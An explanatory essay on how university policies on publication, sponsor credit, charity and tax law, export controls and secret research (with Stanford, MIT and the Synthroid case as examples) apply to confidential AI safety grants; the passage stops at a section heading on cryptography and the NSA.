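# University grant rules and confidential AI safety research

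## Why universities require publication and credit for the grants they host

Government agencies, companies, charitable foundations and, occasionally, rich donors pay for much of the research that universities do. Most of this money comes with written terms, and universities have rules about which terms they will accept. They usually turn down a research grant that would let the funder block publication of the results.

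AI safety research, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, does not always fit those rules. Some of it is confidential, meaning that the people behind it want only a few named readers to see the results, because the results could help somebody build or misuse a dangerous system. Confidential research need not be classified, which means that a government has formally marked it secret and only people with a clearance may see it. There seems to be no public record of a university refusing an AI safety grant over confidentiality, so the evidence for a conflict is indirect. It comes from the written rules and from what happened when other kinds of research conflicted with them.

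### Who holds the grant

When a professor wins a grant, the legal recipient is usually the university. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report on Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (2004) explains that awards there go to a corporation, "The Regents of the University of California", which makes any promises in the award. The president delegates the power to accept money to the chancellors, who delegate it to contract and grant officers. The principal investigator, the researcher in charge of the project, does not have that power.

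A university that hosts a grant signs its terms, administers its money and is responsible for complying with every requirement attached to it, including those on human subjects, animal welfare, laboratory safety, record-keeping, audits and export law. When something goes wrong, the university is liable along with the researcher.

Hosting a grant also costs the university money. Direct costs are those that can be assigned to one project, such as a student's stipend or a block of computer time. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the project's share of what the whole institution uses, such as buildings, electricity, the library and the grants office. Universities usually recover them by adding a percentage to the direct costs. For example, at a rate of 50 per cent, a project with $200,000 of direct costs would bring in $300,000, and the university would keep $100,000 of it for shared expenses.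 The university therefore has its own stake in the award, and a funder who wants confidential work done on campus cannot arrange the confidentiality with the professor alone.

All of this describes a sponsored grant, in which a sponsor pays for a specified line of research under written terms. A gift is money a donor gives without a contract for specified research or results. The donor's label does not decide which it is. The University of California treats private money as a grant if it carries special contractual requirements, if the donor can take it back, or if its conditions direct the research project. A secrecy clause looks like such a condition, so the university would probably treat a "gift" with one as a grant. Gifts are also subject to the same research review and administrative rules as grants. But a donor who trusts a professor's discretion can make a true gift without a written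 secrecy clause, which leaves the university no clause to object to.

### Mission, students and careers

Universities usually justify openness by their mission. The University of California describes its mission as discovering knowledge and spreading it to students and society at large. The stated purpose of Arizona State University's *RSP 406* (2004, last revised March 2025) is to protect research done "in an open and unrestricted manner". Both universities accept pre-publication review, a fixed period in which the sponsor reads the manuscript. Arizona State allows 30 days for it, or 90 days in total if somebody may file a patent. They object to publication restrictions, which are terms that let the sponsor forbid, alter or indefinitely delay the paper.

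To protect academic freedom, the University of California will refuse an award that gives the sponsor a veto over publication, even when the professor is happy to accept it. The university's Academic Senate concedes that the refusal limits what an individual can work on, but defends it as serving the public and the faculty as a whole. The reasoning resembles that behind a union contract, because a sponsor who gets a veto from one laboratory has every reason to ask the next one for the same.

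Students have a more personal stake in publication. A doctoral thesis has to satisfy examiners and normally ends up in a library where anyone can read it, and graduates then rely on published papers to find work. If a sponsor can veto publication, a student could spend four years on a thesis she isn't allowed to submit, under a contract she probably never saw. Arizona State's policy gives both "investigators and students" the right to publish, presumably for this reason.

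Promotion works in much the same way. Tenure committees judge candidates largely by work that outside experts can read and assess, so a report that only six people are authorised to read does little to help a candidate. A senior professor can go a few years without publishing, but a researcher on a short contract usually can't. Being unable to publish harms students and researchers just as much when the sponsor has a good reason for confidentiality.

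### The thyroid study

The strongest argument for the rule is what sponsors have done without it. The standard example comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, described the case in *Thyroid Storm* (1997), the editorial published with the delayed study.

Flint Laboratories made Synthroid, the leading brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone with a market of about $600 million a year. In 1987 the company asked Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher, to compare Synthroid with three competing preparations, and both sides expected Synthroid to perform best. In May 1988 Dong signed a contract under which her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". She assumed the clause was routine. The university did not generally require central review of such contracts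 until 1993, and its lawyers learned of this one only after she had signed it.

By the end of 1990, the results showed that all four preparations were equivalent. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. An earlier lawyer had thought trouble unlikely, but a university lawyer had since told her that, because of the clause, the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. The company dropped its opposition to publication only in November 1996, after a long account in the *Wall Street Journal* and pressure from the Food and Drug Administration. JAMA printed the paper the following April. Dong's team had estimated that switching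 patients to the cheaper preparations might save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the possible cost of the delay to American consumers at more than $2 billion.

Accounts differ on who was to blame for the clause. The University of California Academic Senate later said that the university had agreed to the contract, whereas Rennie says the clause missed the review it should have had. He also describes two readings of the law. Under the narrow one, Dong had signed away her rights and nothing could be done. Under the other, the clause contradicted the purpose of the contract, because a company that hires a university knows that universities publish. The university could have asked a judge to choose between these readings but did not, so the narrow one prevailed by default. An office that screens every contract before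 it is signed avoids having to settle this question.

This case is relevant to a funder who wants to keep a dangerous method away from criminals, because the company's president defended the suppression on grounds of public safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". A sponsor with a bad motive could make the same claim, and a grants officer who reads a veto clause years before there are any results cannot tell whether the sponsor's concern is honest. That seems to me the best reason for a flat rule, and it is also why the rule blocks sponsors with honest safety concerns.

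### Charity and tax law

Universities enjoy tax privileges because they serve the public, and a secret project may not count as doing so. The US test is in Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5), reproduced in Tax Notes' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety*. Scientific research counts as in the public interest if its results are available to the public without discrimination, if it is done for the federal or a state government, or if it aims to benefit the public. Research can meet the last condition if, for example, it is published, helps to educate students or seeks a cure for a disease.

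The IRS applied the test to secrecy in *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976). It found that commercially sponsored research was in the public interest if the research body published the results promptly, waiting only as long as the sponsor reasonably needed to secure a patent. If the body withheld results to suit the sponsor's business, the work was an "unrelated trade or business", and an exempt body may owe tax on income from such work.

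The regulation lets a university carry on some research outside its exempt purposes as long as such research is not its primary purpose. It also refers to provisions that exempt some research income from the tax. It does not support the view, which administrators sometimes imply, that a university could lose its exemption over one secret contract. The IRS did not consider the case of results withheld because they were dangerous, and a university could argue that such work still aims to benefit the public. US tax law is therefore a fairly weak reason to refuse a confidential safety grant.

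English law is stricter. The Charity Commission's *Research by Higher Education Institutions*, first published in June 2009 (Taxation, 2009) and updated after the Charities Act 2011, covers universities in England and Wales. Under this guidance, research is charitable only if the subject is useful, the university intends to disseminate what it learns, and the public benefits. For sponsored collaborations, the Commission normally expects dissemination within six months of completion, and longer delays need stronger justification. If the results are never disseminated, the university can justify the work only as fundraising, and should normally run any substantial amount of it through a separate trading company. Universities have written this into their own procedures. The University of Warwick's *Charities Act* page, for example, makes public benefit a condition of authorising any research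 contract.

The guidance does allow a university to limit access to research institutions and to people with sufficient reason to study the material, provided that it catalogues the material and makes its existence known. The Commission also weighs public benefit against any "detriment or harm". It had commercial partners in mind rather than dangerous algorithms, but both points would help a university that wanted to publish a finding and restrict access to the details.

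### How a restriction forfeits the fundamental research exclusion

American universities have another reason, export controls, which is the one most likely to stop a contract during administrative review. US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for technology with both civil and military uses. BIS treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Laboratories with many foreign students can operate under this rule largely because of the fundamental research exclusion.

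The idea goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The Reagan administration worried about Soviet-bloc collection of American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities were a minor channel for it. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", and contrasts it with proprietary research and industrial development. It says the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work, the agency must classify it. Otherwise the agency may place no restrictions on it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".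 A critic in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* called that exception a loophole.

The directive binds federal agencies. A private foundation remains free to ask for secrecy and a university remains free to grant it. The consequences of granting it come from section 734.8 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), and they follow in this order:

1. Technology or software that arises from fundamental research and is "intended to be published" falls outside these export rules altogether.
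2. Results meet that description only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them "without restriction".
3. A sponsor may review the manuscript without upsetting this, but only to protect patent rights, with no more than a temporary delay, or to catch proprietary information that the sponsor itself supplied. (Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres have a separate allowance.)
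4. If the researchers accept a wider restriction, the results no longer count as intended for publication, and the exclusion goes. The University of California advises its staff that a review in which the sponsor considers whether to withhold the results is already enough.
5. When every restriction has expired or the sponsor has lifted it, the exclusion comes back.

A funder that restricts publication for safety reasons probably cannot avoid the problem by relying on the fourth step. The regulation's definition of fundamental research mentions restrictions accepted "for proprietary or national security reasons", and a private foundation's fear of misuse is arguably neither, but the second step has no such qualification. Removing the sponsor does not solve the problem either. Under a note to the same section, technology of a kind that the rules cover becomes subject to them once a researcher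 or institution decides on its own to keep it restricted. The rules are more lenient about US government review. Research that goes through it voluntarily still qualifies as fundamental when its authors release it in line with the outcome.

A doctoral student on a visa may still be able to work on a restricted grant that her laboratory takes. The university must first check whether the rules control the technology for her country, and Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* page lists several situations in which no licence is necessary. If she needs one, the university must obtain it before she sees the material, and UT Martin, a campus of the University of Tennessee, warns that licences may not be available for some countries. Louisiana Tech University requires a separate licence for each foreign student on each controlled project, plus a plan for keeping the technology away from everyone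 without one. In practice, she might lose access to the code, the shared drive and half of the group meetings, while a classmate with permanent residence keeps full access because the deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents. This conflicts with the principles of universities that select researchers on merit and refuse to sort them by citizenship. Mistakes can bring civil and criminal penalties for the researcher and the university.

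Under the regulation's wording, a university would lose the exclusion only for the technology in question, and there is no sign that one restricted project would affect other departments. Universities are nervous all the same, and risking the exclusion for one grant would be unwise while it is under political attack. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats Directive 189 as still current but describes growing pressure on it in Washington, including a September 2025 bill that would deny federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with a broad class of Chinese institutions.

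### Two kinds of credit, and the choice not to publish

"Credit" here means two things. Acknowledgement is the public naming of the funder, and it mainly serves the reader. Someone weighing a drug trial wants to know whether the drug's maker paid for it, and Dong disclosed in the covering letter to JAMA that Boots had. Authors' credit is recognition for the people who did the work, and it feeds the hiring and promotion decisions described above. Readers lose a check on bias if the results are published but the donor stays anonymous, and researchers lose recognition they need for their careers if the donor is named but nobody sees the findings.

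Publication does not guarantee authors' credit, either. While Dong's paper was blocked, company employees published her team's data in a 16-page article that drew the opposite conclusion and, as Rennie reports, did not acknowledge the people who had done the study. Researchers who keep a finding confidential also risk losing credit to whoever rediscovers and publishes it. As a partial remedy, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend storing withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would let researchers prove later that they made the finding first. The recommendation appears in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, their 2023 review for AI companies.

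Most campus rules protect the freedom to publish but do not require publication. Arizona State University gives its investigators a right to publish without ordering them to use it, and the University of California asks whether an award leaves the results publishable. A professor who decides to withhold a dangerous result, with no sponsor involved, does not obviously break either rule. The Charity Commission comes much closer to imposing a duty: "Any research which results in useful knowledge must be disseminated." That duty falls on the institution, whatever the researcher would prefer.

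So a funder who wants discretion may do better to choose a discreet researcher than to write a confidentiality clause into the grant. In the United States, this avoids breaking the typical campus rule but leaves open whether export controls apply. In England, the university still has to explain why useful knowledge was not published.

### Why AI safety researchers want confidentiality

Four concerns lie behind most requests to keep AI safety work confidential, and some are far easier to fit into university rules than others.

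An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A study might, for example, show in detail how to strip the safeguards from an AI model, or how to use one to plan an attack. Wasil and colleagues stress that researchers can reverse a decision to withhold a finding but not a decision to release it. They also note that withholding findings has drawbacks, chiefly that outside researchers lose the chance to spot errors and test where systems are dangerous. The hazard often lies in the details, so researchers can in principle publish the conclusion and withhold those details.

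Unrepaired vulnerabilities are easier to handle. A researcher finds a flaw in a system that people already use and wants to give its maker time to fix it before making it public. The need for secrecy ends with the repair, and universities already tolerate delays of 30 or 90 days. If the researchers choose the delay and mean to publish afterward, their results still seem to count as "intended to be published" under export rules. The position is worse if the maker is the sponsor and imposes the delay by contract, because waiting for a repair is not one of the permitted purposes of a sponsor's review.

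Proprietary access terms apply when a company lets academics study a model's inner workings, or an unreleased version of it, on condition that they protect the company's secrets. The export rules allow a sponsor to check that a paper does not inadvertently disclose information the sponsor supplied, but this allowance does not cover the researchers' own findings. A company that could suppress an unflattering finding about its own model would be in the same position as Boots. Any export-controlled technology that the company provides also stays controlled, even if the project is otherwise open.

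The hardest case is an insight that would speed up AI development in general. Work on why a model behaves as it does may also show how to build a more capable one. Wasil and colleagues argue that open publication disproportionately helps the least cautious developers, and they cite a 2023 statement by the AI company Anthropic that it rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. They acknowledge that withholding such work could delay the benefits of AI, but they expect that effect to be small. A university can delay publication until a vulnerability is repaired or a patent is filed, but no similar event marks when an accelerating insight becomes safe to share, and a grants officer cannot check the claim that it is unsafe now. A restriction on these grounds would therefore delay publication indefinitely, and the University of California's policy lists unlimited delays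 among the terms that normally make an award unacceptable.

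## Stanford and MIT: no secret research on campus

Stanford University's rules against secret research would also prohibit an open-ended delay on publication. Those rules came out of a fight over military contracts during the Vietnam War, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a similar fight in the same years. Both universities decided to keep secret research off campus, but some of it continued at a laboratory near each campus.

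### Protest and the Stanford rules

In May 1966, under pressure from professors and students, Stanford's administration admitted that its electronics laboratories had been running a surveillance study for the CIA for eight years. The laboratories also held classified contracts from the armed services. The engineers already knew this, as Leslie explains in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), and they defended it. Frederick Terman, who had built up engineering at Stanford, argued that academic freedom included a professor's right to take on classified work. He said some would call Harvard's policy hypocrisy and others expediency, because Harvard had publicly banned such work but tolerated it when professors did it as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT.

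A faculty subcommittee spent the next year surveying the contracts and largely sided with the engineers. It found little sign that secrecy had harmed academic life and thought keeping students off classified contracts would be paternalistic. The Academic Council, the assembly of Stanford's faculty, adopted rules on 29 September 1967, four weeks after the subcommittee's report.

The rules did not end the argument, partly because protesters had a bigger target in the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Stanford had founded SRI in 1946 as a non-profit to do contract research for businesses and serve the university's educational purposes. Commercial clients did not cover its costs, so a new director sought military contracts, which made up nearly two-thirds of its revenue by 1965. Some of this work concerned chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Thailand. By 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional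 staff, compared with about 1,000 faculty at the university.

On 9 April 1969 students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which housed most of the classified work on campus, and held it for nine days. They used its print shop to publish exposés of the laboratory's research. On 18 April about 8,000 people gathered outdoors to debate the issue and voted overwhelmingly to commend the protesters for drawing attention to it. The dean of engineering, hoping to head off harsher restrictions, announced that his school would stop accepting classified contracts. On 24 April the faculty senate went further and passed a resolution that in effect banned classified research from campus. About $2 million of the electronics laboratories' contracts no longer qualified under the new rule.

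Most members of a faculty-student committee wanted Stanford to sell SRI to itself, with a covenant against "morally offensive" research. Others thought such covenants too vague and preferred to get the best price and spend the money well, while a radical minority wanted the university to take control of SRI and change its research. In May the trustees decided to sell without restrictions, because they thought restrictions would cripple a good laboratory. The price was 1 per cent of SRI's annual gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At the 1969 revenue of $58 million, paying the full $25 million would have taken about 43 years.

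When Stanford's Systems Techniques Laboratory closed that autumn, 25 of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 of contracts with them. The protesters had wanted the military research to end, but at least some of it continued at SRI.

### What the Stanford policy forbids

The senate's 1969 resolution is still the core of Stanford's *Openness in Research* (1969). The policy was called "Secrecy in Research" until the senate renamed it in October 2000, according to Stanford's *Recent Policy Updates*. The current version dates from April 2016. A faculty committee took up the policy for annual review in January 2026, as Stanford's *Academic Council Committee on Research* records, and Stanford lists no amendment between then and September 2026. The dean of research, David Studdert, asked whether the university should revisit the policy during a faculty debate about foreign influence on research,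 according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty debate undue foreign influence in research*.

Stanford will not host a research programme that requires secrecy. A programme requires secrecy if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Some part of the documents that set up the grant is not freely publishable.
2. There is good reason to expect that an outside sponsor will restrict publication of the project's documents for more than 90 days, which is the time Stanford thinks a sponsor reasonably needs to check a manuscript for its own confidential information.
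3. The work depends on confidential data so central to it that a team member without access could not take a full part in the intellectual work.

The senate's resolution also kept the 1967 rules, with amendments. Under these rules, Stanford may not accept a grant that restrains it from disclosing the grant's existence, the general subject of the research, the funder or the results. Students may not start a thesis that has a substantial possibility of ending up secret, and a secret thesis cannot earn a degree. Secret work also does not count towards appointment or promotion, because the university considers only work that its entire Advisory Board, the faculty panel that reviews such cases, can examine.

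There are exceptions, most of them narrow. A funder can stay anonymous if the money does not call for a specified line of inquiry. A private funder can also stay anonymous on a sponsored grant, but only with a justifiable reason to protect an individual's privacy. Researchers may accept confidential information from outsiders and let them check the manuscript for it. The outsiders must do this quickly, identify the sentences they object to and not try to block publication for any other reason. Export-controlled information is acceptable if it is peripheral to the project. Other provisions protect people researchers interview and people who wrote private papers.

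The policy allows publication delays of up to 90 days for patents or the sponsor's comments, provided there is no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or demand substantive changes. Results from clinical trials at several sites can wait up to 24 months after the last site finishes. The dean of research can approve other long delays if they are in the best interests of the research. The request must explain the reason for the delay, identify who will control publication, and include terms that let the investigator publish within a defined period "regardless of other considerations". Professors may not involve students or trainees in a project whose delay could hold up a thesis or a trainee's publications.

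All of these rules concern secrecy, regardless of a project's subject. In 2007 sixty professors questioned Stanford's part in a five-year, $105 million computing programme with the Army. Stanford Magazine's *No Conflict Found in Army Agreement* (2008) reported that the senate's research committee found no conflict with the policy, because the programme involved no classified research on campus or by Stanford faculty. The committee did not address the ethics of military research. By the same reasoning, research into dangerous AI capabilities is acceptable at Stanford as long as it is open.

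### A $400,000 grant to test a dangerous capability

Suppose a private foundation offers a Stanford professor $400,000 over two years to find out whether AI models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The foundation wants to keep its funding secret. It also wants the results to go only to itself and to the developers of any model found to be capable of such an attack.

Keeping the foundation anonymous would break two provisions. Stanford has to be free to disclose who is paying and to publish the grant agreement, which would name the foundation. The exception for anonymous money without a specified line of inquiry does not apply, because this grant specifies one. A living donor who feared harassment might have a good enough privacy reason, but a foundation that only wants to avoid attention probably does not. The simplest fix is to name the foundation. It could instead remain anonymous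 by giving the professor's group $400,000 for AI safety research in general, but then it would have no say over whether the group tested a capability, or which one.

Restricting the results to a few readers is the more serious problem. It bars Stanford from disclosing them for far longer than 90 days. The exception for short delays doesn't apply, because everyone knows from the start that the sponsor means to prevent publication. The dean couldn't approve the restriction either, since even a long delay has to end at a time the agreement defines.

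The foundation would therefore have to accept a publication date. The team could send its results to the affected developers as soon as it had them, give them 90 days to repair their models, and then publish. If the repairs were likely to take longer, the dean could approve a longer delay, such as a year, provided that the professor could publish at the end of it even if the repairs were unfinished. A doctoral student could work on the 90-day version, but not on the year-long one if it might delay her thesis or papers.

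As under the export rules, it would be safer for the researchers to choose the waiting period than for the foundation to impose it through a review. The policy lets sponsors comment on manuscripts, but Stanford's *Openness in Research Checklist* tells staff to refer an agreement upwards if the sponsor can review for anything other than patents or its own proprietary information. Staff would therefore have to refer an agreement that let the foundation review for dangerous content.

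Suppose the foundation also supplies a secret set of test tasks. Somebody who had not seen the tasks could hardly judge whether a model had succeeded at them, so they are central to the research. Giving the whole team access would not obviously help, because the criterion is whether a person without access could participate fully. Stanford accepts non-disclosure agreements only for information that is "substantially remote" from the intellectually significant parts of a project. That would include a password for the foundation's server but not the tasks, so the team would do better to write its own tasks.

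The revised grant doesn't require anyone to publish a working attack. Stanford's rules on publication limit what a sponsor may demand, so the professor could publish the models' success rates and leave out the attack code on her own judgement. Colleagues might object, because the policy begins with a principle of open access to data and methods as well as results. But the foundation would still get most of what it wanted, at least if developers can fix the weakness. If the finding would stay dangerous indefinitely, no publication date would satisfy the foundation, and Stanford could not take the grant.

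### Universities that leave room for exceptions

Other universities are more flexible and would treat the same grant quite differently. The University of Michigan would still reject it if the sponsor insisted on staying unnamed, because the university must be able to disclose an award's existence, its sponsor and a non-confidential description of the work. It makes no exception for a donor's privacy, but it will consider restrictions on the results. Delays of up to 180 days need no special approval. A longer delay, a sponsor's veto or a term that makes the university's own results confidential goes to a special review of whether the restriction is reasonable.

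The form for that review, the University of Michigan's *Publication Restriction Project Team Impact*, requires investigators to explain how the restriction would affect students' education, scholarly exchange and the management of staff and facilities. They must also say whether they will warn students and potential co-authors before those people join the project. A safety researcher could answer honestly and might well get approval, but the form has no question about whether publication itself would be harmful.

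Indiana University does consider the purpose of a restriction. Under its policy *Research Funding Imposing Restrictions on Publication* (2013), the university turns down money that makes publication depend on the funder's approval unless the researcher obtains an exception. Reviewers look less favourably on restrictions that give a business a competitive advantage than on those that serve national security or the "public weal". They presume against an exception if the restriction benefits one company and has no public value, affects much of the work of untenured faculty or graduate students, or closes off a substantial area of inquiry. The $400,000 grant could avoid all three conditions if tenured faculty did the work and the restriction covered only the attack methods. The dean would then have to approve a written plan stating who bears the costs and how the university will protect the careers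 of the people involved.

Indiana also requires no exception when researchers can reasonably expect the work to serve the public good rather than the private benefit of one sponsor. Read literally, this would cover most AI safety grants, but it probably wouldn't cover results that stay secret permanently, because the policy's example is government research whose data will appear in public databases or documents.

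The University of Louisville allows restricted work on conditions close to a compromise many safety researchers would accept. Its policy, *Classified or Sensitive Research* (2010), requires either that the restricted results be a small part of the whole or that the sponsor allow the team to publish a version without the sensitive material. The work must have academic merit, and the restrictions must not damage anyone's chances of promotion, tenure or contract renewal. The university must also be free to publish the names of the sponsor and the principal investigator, the project title and the amount of funding. Students cannot use the research for a thesis or coursework.

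So a named foundation could in principle keep the attack methods secret at Louisville permanently, if it let the team publish an overview. But a private foundation may not qualify. The university wrote the policy for results whose disclosure would harm US national security, and its definition of sensitive research refers to approval by a "sponsoring agency or other governmental entity".

The University of Utah's *Openness in Research* is close to a flat ban, since the university does not conduct secret research or let its faculty do so there. By contrast, the University of Calgary's *Publications and Sponsored Research Guidelines* allow the university to waive its right to publish in "very limited scenarios", such as projects without students or public funding. Under the University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research*, a committee of mostly faculty considers unusual restrictions, and applicants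 must explain how the public might benefit even though they cannot publish freely.

| University | Usual limit on delay | Who can approve more |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 90 days | Dean of research, up to a defined date |
| University of Michigan | 180 days | Department chair, dean and vice president for research assess the request |
| Indiana University | None stated, but no funder veto | Dean of the school or unit, with a written plan |
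| University of Louisville | Typically 90 days | Dean and executive vice president, or the provost if they disagree |
| Arizona State University | 90 days | Research administrators, through a publication waiver |
| University of Oregon | 90 days | Research office for patents and similar filings, faculty-led committee for most other restrictions |
| University of Utah | Generally 90 days | No route stated |
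| University of Calgary | Six months, for patents and similar filings | The university, in very limited cases |

Unlike a flat rule, an exception committee can weigh the reason for secrecy, but it also has to judge whether the sponsor's concern is honest. Among these universities, only Indiana and Oregon explicitly consider public benefit when deciding on a private sponsor's restriction, so a safety funder would probably have its best chance there.

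### Restrictions that researchers impose on themselves

Arizona State University is unusual in mentioning restrictions that no sponsor has asked for. Its *Proprietary Research* (2017) and *Classified Research* (1986) policies, both revised in March 2026, contain the same sentence confirming that they do not prohibit "self-imposed restrictions based upon the professional ethics of a particular discipline".

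This helps a researcher who decides for herself to withhold a dangerous method only if she can show that the restriction comes from the ethics of her discipline. Doctors and anthropologists have long-standing codes on confidentiality. AI researchers have proposals about what to withhold, such as those of Wasil and colleagues, but nothing as settled. The university is also subject to Arizona's public records law, with some exemptions, so deciding not to publish a file does not by itself exempt it from a records request. The university asks for its agreements on proprietary research to state that it is subject to this law.

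The restriction must also be the researcher's own choice. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a report by an MIT faculty committee, reports that MIT professors occasionally felt pressure to make unwritten agreements with sponsors that restricted access to results or gave the sponsor an early look. The committee understood why professors agreed, since the funding often seemed to depend on it, but wanted MIT to discourage such deals. It warned that a project could lose its exemption from export controls through an unwritten agreement, just as it could through a written clause. A funder who picks a discreet professor should therefore leave the decision about publication to her and not seek a private promise first.

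At Arizona State, a standing committee of five faculty members checks each classified on-campus project that would limit access to a facility. The project must need facilities or people unique to the university and must be a critical public service during an emergency. Students can't count the work towards their degrees, and faculty can't count it towards promotion. These rules don't apply to work that staff do off campus as consultants or while on leave, which is roughly the arrangement Terman had attributed to Harvard.

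### How MIT kept one secret laboratory and gave up another

During the Second World War, MIT ran a laboratory whose work was entirely secret. The Radiation Laboratory, given that name to mislead outsiders, developed radar and grew to nearly 4,000 staff. The secrecy ended with the war, and the laboratory's scientists wrote up what they had learned in 28 volumes, which served as standard textbooks for a generation of engineers.

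Classified work returned to campus after the war. In 1950 the Air Force asked MIT for help with air defence, which led to Lincoln Laboratory. MIT has run the laboratory for the government ever since. Lincoln moved into its own buildings outside Cambridge in the early 1950s because space on campus was short and MIT's president, James Killian, did not believe that the university should do classified research on campus. Classified projects from the campus electronics laboratory moved to Lincoln.

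The Instrumentation Laboratory stayed part of MIT and designed guidance systems for missiles and for the Apollo moon missions. Its military work was heavily classified, and the secrecy affected students too. Until the late 1960s, the laboratory had a "thesis declassification officer".

As protests against the Vietnam War grew in 1969, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review the Lincoln and Instrumentation laboratories. It recommended more civilian work, closer ties with teaching and less classification. MIT's governing body then barred new work on systems intended for operational use as weapons. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT could go on running Lincoln under this restriction but could not remain responsible for the Instrumentation Laboratory. The Instrumentation Laboratory took the name of its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and became an independent non-profit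 in 1973, despite the severe financial consequences for MIT. The restriction covered weapons rather than secrecy, and Lincoln went on doing classified work under MIT's management.

MIT has a separate rule on campus secrecy, which has changed little since 1975. A project needs the provost's approval if its methods, funding or results must be kept secret. In the wording that Chan and colleagues reproduce, MIT accepts that in a very few cases the immediate release of results "would not be in the best interests of society", which describes an information hazard quite well. Since 1990, however, MIT has allowed exceptions only if the work is crucially important to its educational mission and the exception is demonstrably necessary for the national good. MIT declines projects that fail this standard and may suggest doing them off campus.

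Between 1975 and 2002 MIT's provost approved no exceptions, although that period includes MIT's dispute with the National Security Agency over cryptography grants. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* still allows exceptions in "rare instances". MIT's written policy is therefore more open than Stanford's to a permanently confidential AI safety project, but a researcher would have been unwise to count on an exception.

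MIT commissioned the 2002 report after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when government officials were increasingly asking to check papers for "sensitive" information. The committee, led by former Air Force secretary Sheila Widnall, recommended keeping classified research and documents off campus. It also advised MIT to keep refusing "sensitive" reviews, because no one had defined the term and individual contract officers could apply it however they liked. A foundation that asked to remove "hazardous" material from a paper would meet the same objection unless it defined the hazard in advance.

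The committee also disapproved of publishing a result without its method. It argued that science depends on other people being able to replicate the work, so a paper that omits the experimental details is not really science. I think that goes too far for AI safety, since readers can learn something useful from the fact that a model passed a dangerous test even if the test is unpublished, although outsiders could not check the claim.

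The committee proposed loosening the rules only for national emergencies. MIT could then provide expertise and specialised facilities under restricted access, with the provost's permission and a fixed end date. The committee did not regard this as research.

### What an off-campus laboratory solves and what it costs

Off-campus laboratories make it much easier to control access. Chan and colleagues noted that classified research on campus would need locked rooms, separate computer systems and a second set of managers. Heads of department would need security clearances to judge their colleagues' work. Foreign students and visitors would have no access, which would divide the campus into two classes of people. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory already has the guards and the cleared staff. A professor can do the open part of a project in Cambridge and the secret part at Lincoln. Only 15 senior people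 on the main campus need clearances for MIT to oversee the laboratory.

Keeping classified research off campus also protects students. In extraordinary cases, the US government has classified research that began unclassified, and this has affected students' theses. The committee thought this was more likely to happen to a thesis if faculty were doing classified research in the same area on campus.

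But students can lose out when research moves off campus. A professor at an off-campus laboratory may have no active contact with her students for a time, so the committee wanted heads of department to know about such projects from the start. Students may take jobs at Lincoln, and many have written theses there, but MIT does not permit classified theses, and the committee wanted no thesis to depend on classified material. If a supervisor moves to the most interesting part of a problem and that part is classified, her student may have to write about something else.

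Draper partly addresses this problem by keeping its classified work in small secure areas and leaving most of the building unclassified. At the time of the report, it supported 50 to 60 MIT graduate students, with supervisors from both institutions. It also gave universities about $2 million a year for research, most of it to MIT. An AI safety laboratory could copy this arrangement fairly easily, with open projects for students and a locked room for the hazardous tests.

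A laboratory's restrictions can also affect research on campus. Lincoln's contract required government approval before the laboratory made any information public, classified or not. A professor who worked with Lincoln staff could therefore face a Defense Department review of her paper, even if no Lincoln programme had paid for her research. The committee considered such reviews unacceptable for campus research and suggested a separate fund for joint projects that would be exempt from review. A university group that collaborated with a confidential AI safety laboratory would probably need a similar agreement about which papers the laboratory could review.

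Who owns the laboratory also matters. MIT can insist on standards at Lincoln because it runs the laboratory, but it also has to answer for what Lincoln does. Selling SRI freed Stanford from that responsibility but also ended its power to influence SRI's research. The trustees could only say they hoped an independent SRI would take on a stronger social agenda.

The other obstacle is money. Lincoln has had government funding continuously since 1953. SRI lost money until it turned to the military, and it needed about $600,000 in advances from Stanford to survive its early years. A foundation with $400,000 to spend could not start anything comparable and would have to find an existing laboratory willing to do the work. An affiliated non-profit (a separate legal body linked to a university) is a smaller version of the same idea, and the British research agency ARIA later looked to one for AI safety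 research.

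## Cryptography grants and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 1982

In the late 1970s, professors and students on American campuses were doing unclassified research in cryptography, the mathematics of codes, often with ordinary federal grants. The National Security Agency believed that publishing the results would harm the country. Universities could move secret research off campus, but doing the same with this work would not have addressed the agency's concern about publication.

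### Why the agency feared open work on codes

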